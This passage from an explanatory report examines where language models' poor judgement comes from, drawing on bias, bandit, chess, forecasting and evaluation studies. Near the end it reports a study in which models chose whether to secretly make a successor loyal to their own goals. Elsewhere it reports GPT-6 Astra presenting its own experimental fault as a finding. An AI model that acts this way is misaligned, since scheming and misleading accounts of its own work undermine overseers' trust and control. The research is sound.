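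Binz and colleagues found this decline in every kind of experiment, which seems to conflict with the post-trained models' success on lotteries and one-shot games. But the two studies used different measures. Binz and colleagues used the logarithmic loss, which penalises overconfidence, as in the earlier example of the premium product. The other study used a correlation, which depends more on whether the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the decline, though, because the post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's responses less often.

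The loss is not inevitable either, because the effect of later training depends on what it rewards. Centaur, a version of Llama that researchers trained on participants' choices in psychology experiments, predicted human behaviour better than its base model, even on tasks outside its training data.

Becoming less human-like could also be an improvement. The gap between base and post-trained models was especially large on reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suspect that base models reproduce people's mistakes on these tasks and that post-training replaces those mistakes with correct answers. If so, post-training should make a model's own choices less biased.

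### Does tuning add biases?

An early test, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite. It adapted three classic experiments on how sensitive human judgement is to framing.

The decoy effect occurs when adding an irrelevant option changes a choice. Suppose the appliance maker is choosing between a cheap supplier and a better, more expensive one. People become more likely to choose the better supplier when there is also a decoy, a third supplier that charges even more for worse parts, although the decoy should make no difference.

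In the certainty effect, people give extra weight to a sure thing. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, they tend to take the first. Offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain, they tend to take the second. Caution alone can't justify this switch. If u is the value that someone places on a sum of money, and winning nothing has a value of zero, the first choice implies

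0.20 · u(4,000) > 0.25 · u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.80 · u(4,000) > u(3,000), so the same person should also take the gamble in the second pair.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. Itzhak and colleagues compared arguments about real things with arguments of the same form about made-up things.

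The score for each bias is how often a model chose the target option in the version designed to produce the bias, minus how often it chose that option in a neutral version. For example, a model that chose the target option 90% of the time in the first version and 70% in the neutral one would score 0.20. The table lists each base model before its later, more heavily trained versions.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target |
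|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

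Most scores rose, and the certainty and belief biases increased in all three model families. The scores for OpenAI's models are the hardest to interpret because the company did not publish every change between versions. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct give clearer evidence about instruction tuning.

A bias score near zero doesn't necessarily mean good judgement, because a model that ignores the question also scores zero. In the decoy experiment, for example, davinci nearly always chose the last option. OpenAI's models also became more accurate at logic as their belief bias grew, so some of the bias may have appeared only once a model could follow the argument.

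### Swapping the tuning data

The 2023 paper left open whether tuning had created the biases or brought out something already in the base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed this by exchanging the tuning data of two models:

1. They chose two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose published tuned versions leaned in opposite directions on some biases.
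2. They tuned each base model on its usual instruction data, which was Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. They did this three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine such things as the order of the training examples.
3. They then tuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again three times each. This made 12 tuned models in all.
4. They measured 32 biases in every model and wrote each model's results as a list of 32 scores.
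5. They grouped the lists first by base model and then by tuning data, and checked which grouping put similar lists together.

OLMo tuned on Flan should resemble T5 tuned on Flan if the tuning data determined the biases, and OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 if the base model did.

The repeated runs were necessary because the same model and data could produce a strong bias with one random seed and almost none with another. Averaging over three seeds recovered much of the original tuned models' patterns, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A comparison between one base model and one tuned version, like most of those in the 2023 paper, can't separate the effect of tuning from chance.

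Grouping the lists by base model separated them better than grouping them by tuning data. Lists from different base models were on average 12% further apart than lists from the same base model, while lists from different tuning data were 4% further apart than lists from the same tuning data. Most of the swapped models also kept their base model's direction on the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments. The overall pattern reappeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets.

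Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The 12% supports a narrower claim, that the choice of base model mattered more than the choice between these two datasets. Neither choice separated the models sharply. Grouping the models by base model scored 0.10 on a standard measure of how distinct groups are, where the maximum is 1, and grouping them by dataset scored 0.03.

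The two papers emphasise different stages because they make different comparisons. The first compares models before and after tuning. The second compares tuned models with each other, so anything that tuning does to all of them drops out. The scores for belief bias on valid arguments fit both accounts:

| Base model | Before tuning | Published tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.32 |
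| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.50 |

Neither base model shows much bias, so comparing each model before and after tuning suggests that tuning causes the bias. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the tuning data, the direction of the bias mostly stayed the same, so comparing the tuned models suggests that the bias comes from the base model. They describe pretraining as leaving a latent bias that tuning brings out.

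Even if that is right, it is weak evidence that the next-token objective causes the biases. Llama 2 and Mistral both learned by next-token prediction but had different patterns of bias. Their shared objective can't explain that difference, which must come from something else about the base models, such as their training text or design. (T5 and OLMo also differ in their objective, since T5 learned by filling gaps in text.) The controlled swap also covered only instruction data, not the human ratings used in preference training, and it approximated full tuning with a method that changes fewer parameters.

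### Moral advice and research ideas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, favored post-training as the explanation for the biases they found. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between private and public interest to 285 Americans and four chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose to help others about half the time when helping meant taking action, and 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. People helped about half the time in both cases.

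The models also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reversed. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, reversing the question shifted people's judgements by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7. Suppose a model answers "no" 65% of the time both to "Should I close this production line?" and to "Should I keep this production line open?" Its answers then favour closing the line 35% of the time with the first wording and 65% with the second, and an owner who asks only once would not notice the difference.

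The last of four experiments by Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur had neither. Centaur had also been trained further, so further training doesn't always produce these biases. Cheung and colleagues attribute them to tuning for what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

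These experiments test consistency, and consistent advice can still be bad. *SoundnessBench* (2026) is closer to a test of judgement, because it compares models' assessments of research proposals with those of experts. One might expect preference training to make a model too kind to weak ideas. But when the researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen 3.5 model, the two were almost identical:

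| Prompt | Version | Weak ideas recognised | Sound ideas recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Base | 19.0% | 92.5% | 56% |
| Standard | Tuned | 19.2% | 92.8% | 56% |
| Aggressive | Base | 98.7% | 3.4% | 51% |
| Aggressive | Tuned | 89.3% | 17.2% | 53% |

Random guessing would average 50%. The aggressive prompt shifted both models from mostly favourable to mostly unfavourable judgements without making them better at telling weak ideas from sound ones. In this case, the poor judgement was present before instruction tuning, and neither tuning nor the aggressive prompt fixed it. The result concerns a single model, and text from post-trained models may have influenced its pretraining, as it did for Qwen 2.5.

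### Is a base model's output an answer?

In *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) object to much of this work. Pretraining rewards probable text, so a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer has not necessarily failed. For example, a textbook may print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake. A base model trained on such books could correctly continue a question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A program that reads only the "C" would count this as a reasoning error.

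Chan and colleagues compare this to testing whether a program that classifies tumours can identify a patient's sex. If the program did worse with older patients, that would not reveal a bias in a program trained to identify sex, because it was not trained for that task.

Chan and colleagues also tested 13 base models on two kinds of prompt. One kind had a valid conclusion, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where it follows that Sam made dinner. The other kind replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner", from which it doesn't follow that Ann had lunch. Across 7,600 prompts of each kind, most of the models usually completed both by taking the name that had appeared only once and repeating the words that had followed it. Copying could therefore explain both the right answers and the wrong ones. They did not give these prompts to post-trained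 models, so the experiment can't show whether later training replaces copying with reasoning.

The objection is strongest where a study treats a base model's answers as choices. It applies to the near-zero scores in the 2023 bias paper and to the Llama base model that showed no bias in the moral dilemmas. GPT-4-Base in the war games is an extreme case, because its output included copied instructions and nonsense.

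The objection is much weaker for the predictions of human decisions, where the right answer is whatever a person did. Predicting what people write is close to what pretraining rewards, so if the comparison was unfair to either model, it was probably unfair to the post-trained one. The instruction to predict a person's decision was a reasonable safeguard against that. The objection also doesn't fit well with the results for research ideas. If the base model had not been judging the proposals at all, its figures would be unlikely to match the tuned model's to within 0.3 percentage points.

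### Which controls help?

Base models often fail to give any of the permitted answers, so researchers instead read the probability the model assigns to each one. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which tested how well models judge the views of groups of people, the largest Gemma 3 base model gave usable responses to only 19 of 120 items. But reading probabilities produces an answer from any model, even one whose most likely continuation was another question. Itzhak and colleagues also corrected for the base models' general preference for certain answers, such as "Option 2", by measuring how probable each was after the word "Answer:" alone. This correction removes a bias towards particular words, but it doesn't show whether the model was responding to the question.

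Giving a base model and its post-trained version the same prompt can bias the comparison. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how often models gave up a correct answer after a misleading hint. In chat format, post-training appeared to make this more common in four of six model families. In plain text, which both kinds of model can handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Most of the base models had answered so few questions correctly in chat format that they had hardly any correct answers to give up. This may also partly explain why Gupta and colleagues had earlier found that base models rarely changed their answers.

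A better control is to confirm that the base model can do the task before adding the misleading material, and then to compare the two models only on questions that both answer correctly without it. Testing both formats also helps. The strategic-game study tested both and got nearly the same result, which is strong evidence that format does not explain it.

Worked examples in the prompt show a base model what kind of answer to give. Chan and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the model may copy the examples' format or how often each answer appears, without doing the task. In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues gave base models examples of unrelated choices, such as between a white shirt and a black one. The models' bias scores mostly stayed low, but Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 its tuned version scored without examples. For that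 bias, the original gap between the two Mistral models reflected the prompt as well as the training.

Chan and colleagues accept instruction tuning as a control, along with techniques that steer a base model to follow instructions at runtime. Light tuning has its own drawback. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no misleading hints, and in chat format it then followed such hints at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples.

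The attention heads, the parts of the network that respond to the hints, already existed in the base model. Copying the base model's relevant weights into a post-trained model barely changed how often it gave way. Pretraining apparently built the mechanism and tuning made it active in chat, much as Itzhak and colleagues suggest for other biases. A small amount of tuning can therefore produce the failure whose origin a researcher is trying to trace, even if the tuning examples don't resemble it. Tuning on two hundred examples of computer code raised the rate of giving way to about the same level as full instruction tuning did.

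## How much changes when models are trained on results?

If the next-token objective by itself made models poor advisers, training them on a different objective should make them better. One way to test this is outcome training, which rewards correct results instead of probable text. But improvement wouldn't prove that the objective had been the problem, because rewarding results also gives a model information that its training text may have lacked, such as which move wins a game of chess.

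### What a reward for results can reach

Outcome training can reinforce only answers that the model already produces, so its success depends on how often the model produces a correct one. Suppose a model attempts every question 16 times. If it answers a question correctly one time in ten, there is an 81% chance that at least one attempt is correct. If it answers correctly one time in 1,000, the chance is 1.6%.

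In 2025 researchers began to argue over whether training models on results adds abilities or only brings out those the base model already has. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main positions. Yue and colleagues found that base models solve at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts, and concluded that the training mostly sharpens existing habits. Yuan and colleagues argued that the training combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw both, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

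Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@16 measures how much it can solve with some luck. Training can raise the first and lower the second, as in this invented example with two puzzles:

| | Chance of solving puzzle A | Chance of solving puzzle B | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
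|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 30% | 91% |
| After training | 95% | 1% | 48% | 57% |

A user who asks once is better off with the model trained on results, but the original model is better for someone who can check 16 answers.

### Chess from start to finish

Repeating the pretraining of a large language model dozens of times to see how it affects later stages would be too expensive. Shen and colleagues therefore built small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, that read and write only chess moves. They pretrained the models with the ordinary next-token loss on human games from the website Lichess. They then tuned them on puzzles in which a list of possible continuations came before the answer, so that the models learned to consider several lines before moving. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched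 the solution and 0 otherwise.

Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final score very well. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a lot. Models that had read more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues fit the results with

score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

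where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computing power spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The function g gives the points a model gains each time C grows tenfold, and it rises mainly with T. The formula holds only while the scores are still well below their ceiling.

These results count against the strong form of the pretraining explanation. A model that became better at predicting ordinary players' moves, including their blunders, also became better at finding the best move once training rewarded it for doing so. The results count equally against the view that good judgement comes entirely from rewards. When the total budget was small, Shen and colleagues got the best results by using nearly all of it for pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning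 rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in every run, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly. To see why, the researchers compared each model's probabilities for the legal moves before and after this stage. If training only sharpened the earlier preferences, it would act like a lower temperature and raise every probability to the same power. The changes fit this pattern only moderately well, because the effect differed from position to position. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Those wrong moves were never rewarded directly, so they presumably gained from habits that had been rewarded on other puzzles.

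This supports both sides of the 2025 debate, though the evidence for new abilities is weaker than it first appears. A move with a probability just under 5% has about a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so the model could already produce some of the moves that training "discovered". The models' reasoning also became broader but not deeper, and they still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

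Shen and colleagues found the same link between pretraining and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text. It is unknown whether this link holds for strategy, since chess puzzles and mathematics problems both come with answers.

Rewarding a model for results also leaves its reasons unchecked. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to name the best chess move and then applied reinforcement learning. The model played very well, but its written reasoning often did not match the move it chose. When the model was tuned on sequences of several moves instead, it played at a similar strength and its reasoning matched its moves. An appliance maker who won't see the result of a decision for years has to judge a recommendation by its reasons, and so would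 need a model whose reasoning matches what it recommends.

### Trying new options

Most business decisions involve options whose value nobody knows until someone tries them, unlike a chess puzzle, where the whole board is visible. Researchers study this problem with bandit tasks, named after slot machines. A player has several buttons with unknown average payoffs and must divide a limited number of presses between the best button so far and others that might be better.

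Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave such problems to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers, from JKU Linz and Google DeepMind, compared them with a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In its usual form, UCB presses the button with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how often the player has tried that button. Suppose that after 20 presses a red button has paid 0.6 on average over 15 presses, and a blue one 0.4 over 5. Their values are 1.23 and 1.49, so UCB tries blue again because it knows less about it. A greedy player would stay with red.

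The models were mostly greedy. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the larger two tried 65%. They rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses. When the researchers told them to answer without reasoning first, all three tried about 25%.

The smallest model also copied whatever its prompt contained most often. When one button appeared repeatedly in the history, it chose that button 96% of the time, even if the payoffs were poor. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from pretraining. That is reasonable, but the largest model also learned by next-token prediction and mostly didn't have the habit.

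The oddest failure appeared when they told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In those cases it went on to press that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64%.)

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on the payoffs. Both got closer to the best possible total. These are some of the changes in the smallest model, with tic-tac-toe scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss:

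| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most frequent button, with up to ten repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves, average score | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a strong search program, average score | −0.95 | 0.00 |

Training on results improved decisions, as the pretraining explanation predicts. The improvement was incomplete, because the model tried only 12% more buttons. Giving it a bonus point during training each time it tried a new button helped much more, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The model had not learned enough about the value of trying new buttons from the payoffs alone.

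Another result in the same paper counts against blaming the next-token loss. The researchers had UCB play 32,000 games and trained the smallest model to imitate the records. The training used no reward, only the kind of loss used in pretraining, and the model performed about as well as UCB. Imitation worked because the examples were good. It also avoided the problem Ortega and colleagues found with informed experts, since UCB's choices depend only on the history of payoffs, which the model is also given.

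But someone first had to know that UCB was worth copying, and nobody has an equivalent algorithm for choosing a product line. The button-pressers also found out immediately what each choice had earned and could choose again 49 times, while an owner who closes a production line makes that choice only once.

### Forecasts, where the result arrives late

Training models to forecast real events would make outcome training more like giving advice. The question of whether a rival will open a factory by June has a definite answer, but nobody can look it up in January. Reward design matters more in forecasting than in chess, because a good forecast is a probability rather than just a correct answer.

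Suppose the factory has a 60% chance of opening. A reward of 1 point for a correct "yes" or "no" encourages guessing, as it does on benchmarks, so a model would do best to say "yes" every time. Forecasters therefore usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. When the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

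p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p, so a model minimises this penalty only by forecasting 60%. Outcome training can therefore encourage good calibration or overconfidence, depending on what the developer rewards.

The logarithmic loss used in pretraining would encourage calibration just as well if the training text recorded what really happened. According to the wrong-target argument, this is the change in data that is needed.

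Results are also a weak signal of which forecast is better, whereas one check is enough to show that an arithmetic answer is wrong. Suppose one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 70%, on separate events that each have a 60% chance. The first forecaster's expected penalty is lower by only 0.01 per question. On any single question the penalties differ by far more than that, and the second forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The first forecaster's expected advantage exceeds two standard errors only after about 380 settled questions.

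Developers can avoid the wait by using past events, as long as the model's training text ends before those events. Otherwise the model may repeat the answer from that text instead of forecasting it.

Even an excellent forecaster would answer only part of the appliance maker's question, because only the forecast for the strategy the owner chooses can be checked against a result.

### Work that only people can mark

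A lot of work falls between a proof and a five-year strategy, in that a knowledgeable person can judge it once it is finished but a program cannot. Models have improved more slowly at this kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is known for a chart on which the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long people need for them, doubled every four months. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

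The research group Epoch AI grades models by hand on tasks from its own work, using the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Both did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or working out a pattern from examples.

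GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgement in an otherwise competent piece of work. While running a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, although its own results contained the information it needed to recognise the fault.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met Epoch's employee standard by November. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. The human markers saw something that benchmarks that a program can mark had evidently missed.

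Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. We would expect this gap if outcome training drives progress and requires results that are easy to check. But open-ended tasks are often also longer and depend more on unstated context, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the lack of an easy check causes it.

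### Choosing what to predict

Forecasting first requires judgement about which quantity to forecast. Zhang and Coston (2026) tested this judgement in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, using three settings where past decisions had changed the recorded results. One was a child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide whether to investigate a report. They need to know how likely the child is to be reported again if they do not investigate.

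In a hypothetical set of 100 similar reports, staff investigated 80, and 10% of those children were reported again, perhaps because the families received help. Of the 20 children whose cases staff did not investigate, 50% were reported again, so the overall rate is 18%. A program trained on all 100 records would rate such children as low-risk and advise against investigating, even though the risk without an investigation is 50%. In the study's notation, the program estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome Y for people with features X, but staff need E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome without intervention. If staff chose whom to investigate using only the recorded features, training on the cases they did not investigate solves the problem.

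Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write such prediction programs, 30 times for each combination of dataset and prompt. The other settings were a health programme for patients with complex needs and a job-training scheme. Some prompts described only the general problem and the data. Others added a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, without specifying a method. The table shows how often the code estimated the right quantity.

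| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, general problem only | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Newer models, general problem only | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older models, setting described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, setting described | 100% | 99% | 99% |

When the prompt also spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, both groups of models were right at least 99% of the time.

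The newer models probably scored high on the employment dataset without a description because of their training text. Researchers on cause and effect have written about that dataset for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from this literature. The models did far worse on the same statistical problem in a less familiar setting, much as one would expect from the frequency argument.

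When given only the general problem, the newer models explained in 57% of their child-welfare answers that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but then gave code that ignored this. Most of those answers did warn that the predictions reflected past practice. A careful reader would notice the warning, but users may not read that carefully. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about how to analyse data.

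The appliance maker faces the same problem when a model predicts sales from the records of similar firms, as in the earlier example of strong and weak brands. In Zhang and Coston's study, newer models usually accounted for such effects once the prompt described them, but an owner who has never thought about these effects won't describe them.

### Is feedback the bottleneck?

These results suggest a third explanation, that models judge badly because feedback on the consequences of decisions is scarce, and no objective can supply information missing from the data. On this view, the cause is neither the next-token objective nor a particular kind of post-training. This goes further than the missing-feedback argument, which is only that pretraining fails to penalise bad advice. It implies that rewarding results doesn't help much either when few results are available.

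| Task | What can supply the reward | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof-checking program | Usually at once |
| Chart or research plan | A person who judges the finished work | Within hours or days |
| Forecast of an event | The event | After weeks or years |
| Choice of strategy | The result of the chosen strategy only | After years, mixed with luck |

The explanation accounts for why models advanced fastest where answers are easy to check, most dramatically in the mathematical proofs of 2026, and why human ratings help less with strategy than with facts. It also fits the bandit study, in which either payoffs or good examples improved the models' choices, so changing the objective was not the only remedy. It predicts that human strategists should be unreliable too.

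The main objection is that models often fail to use knowledge they already have. In Zhang and Coston's study, a short description of the setting raised the newer models from 2% to 99% on healthcare, although the description contained no results to learn from and nobody retrained the models. Gemma 2 calculated the right button and then pressed another one. GPT-6 Astra misread a fault in its own experiment. A lack of knowledge about consequences did not cause these failures, though more feedback during training might still fix them.

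Progress on work that can't be checked automatically also counts against the explanation, at least in its strict form. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare AI agents' work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web applications, with a paid professional's work. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, though better supporting software may account for some of the rise. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks may be carrying over to these projects. However, human judgement of finished work is itself feedback, and developers can buy more of it, which they can't do with the results of strategies that no firm has tried.

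Epoch's employees have no program that grades their research plans, yet they meet a standard that the models miss. Either they have had more useful feedback than it appears, for instance from colleagues, or they learn more from each example. If they learn more from each example, models fall short partly because they learn less efficiently, and a better training method could help without any new data on consequences.

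The scarce-feedback explanation is therefore strongest for errors on questions whose answers depend on how particular strategies turn out, and much weaker for mistakes in setting up a problem. The appliance maker could get advice with both kinds of error. A fuller prompt might lead the model to include the question of what this firm's customers would do at each price, but it would not supply the number who would buy the premium kettle.

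## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

An experiment can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. Ideally, researchers would build many versions of the same model, changing one thing each time, and count how often each version makes a particular mistake, such as recommending the premium product to firms whose circumstances favour low cost. They could change the pretraining text, the pretraining objective, preference training, outcome training or the prompt.

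The pretraining explanation leads to different predictions depending on whether the next-token loss or the text causes the mistakes. If the loss is responsible, training on the same text with another objective should reduce the mistakes. Training on other text with the same loss should leave them about as common, though the most common mistake may change. If the text is responsible, the results should be reversed. If post-training creates the mistakes, base models should make few of them whatever their text and objective. If scarce feedback is the cause, only changes that add information about consequences should help.

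| Change, with the rest held fixed | Loss responsible | Text responsible | Post-training responsible | Scarce feedback responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other pretraining text | As many mistakes, perhaps with another favourite | Mistakes follow the text, even after post-training | Finished models hardly differ | Fewer only if the text records results |
| Other pretraining objective | Fewer | Little change | Little change | Little change |
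| No preference training | Little change | Little change | Mistakes shrink or change, if this stage causes them | Little change |
| Outcome training added | Fewer | Fewer only where rewards contradict the text | Depends on what earns the reward | Fewer only on questions with known results |
| Other prompt | Little change | Depends on the kind of document the prompt resembles | Depends on the post-training, even with the same base model | Fewer only if the prompt adds facts |

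Only the second row distinguishes the next-token loss from every other possible cause. The table also describes cases in which a single cause is fully responsible for the unreliable advice.

### Why everyday evidence settles little

Most public arguments rely on answers from finished chatbots, which have gone through every stage of training. Suppose a chatbot recommends a premium product to a business owner whose customers care only about price. A critic may post the answer as proof that the model merely predicts text, but someone who blames the raters would expect it too. If the answer is 60% likely under both explanations, seeing it should not change anyone's odds between them.

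A prompt that fixes the problem shows that the model could already give the better answer. For example, an instruction to consider de-escalation more than halved a small model's escalation score in a war game. But this result doesn't distinguish between three possible reasons the model had neglected restraint, which are that restraint is rarely discussed in strategic writing, that post-training rewarded something else, and that the original prompt gave the nations reasons to fight.

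A prompt that fails to change a model's advice doesn't show which stage of training produced the preference either. In the strategy study, no rewording moved the models' choices on differentiation by as much as 2%. If a prompt divides the odds in favour of the premium product by five, a model that starts at 99.9% drops only to 99.5%, while one that starts at 70% drops to 32%. The first model's choice barely changes because its preference is so strong, but that preference could come from nearly unanimous training text or from a reward that exaggerated a 70% majority.

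### When the causes interact

Even a perfect experiment may not yield a single figure for how much of a failure is due to pretraining. Suppose researchers pretrain one model on ordinary business articles and another on case records that include results. They test each with and without preference training, and find these (invented) rates of wrongly recommending the premium product:

| Pretraining text | Without preference training | With preference training |
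|---|---|---|
| Case records | 20% | 30% |
| Business articles | 40% | 80% |

The rate rises by 60 percentage points from the best version to the worst, from 20% to 80%. The share of that rise we attribute to the text depends on which change we make first. If we change the text first, the rate rises from 20% to 40%, so the text accounts for 20 of the 60 points, or a third. If we add preference training first, the rate rises from 20% to 30%, and changing the text then adds 50 points, or five sixths of the total.

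Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two causes interact:

80 − 20 = 20 (text alone) + 10 (preference training alone) + 30 (interaction)

Half of the increase appears only when both causes are present. Perhaps a model that has read many premium articles argues for the premium product more persuasively, so raters reward it more. Averaging over the two orders in which the causes can be added (the Shapley value in game theory) assigns 35 points, or 58% of the increase, to the text. This convention is reasonable, but it hides that changing the text matters far more once preference training is in place, so researchers would do better to publish all four rates.

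Interactions are likely even if raters treat every model alike. If a fixed advantage in reward multiplies the odds of a mistake by six, a mistake that the base model makes 5% of the time becomes 19 percentage points more common (24%), while one that it makes 50% of the time becomes 36 points more common (86%).

### Changing the training text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a different failure. It tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, all pretrained with the next-token loss on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents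 about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the systems acted badly, and in the other's they acted well.

All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. Each test question offered a good action and a bad one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column shows the results when a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

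| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Every model was trained with the same loss, so the loss cannot explain the differences between the rows. After post-training, the model trained on good examples still chose the bad action much less often than the others, as we would expect if the training text is partly responsible.

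The two causes also interacted, since post-training improved the model trained on ordinary text but made the one with good examples slightly worse. Together, the good examples and post-training lowered the rate by 31.5 points. The examples account for 113% of that drop if they are added first, because post-training then raises the rate slightly, and for 69% if post-training is added first.

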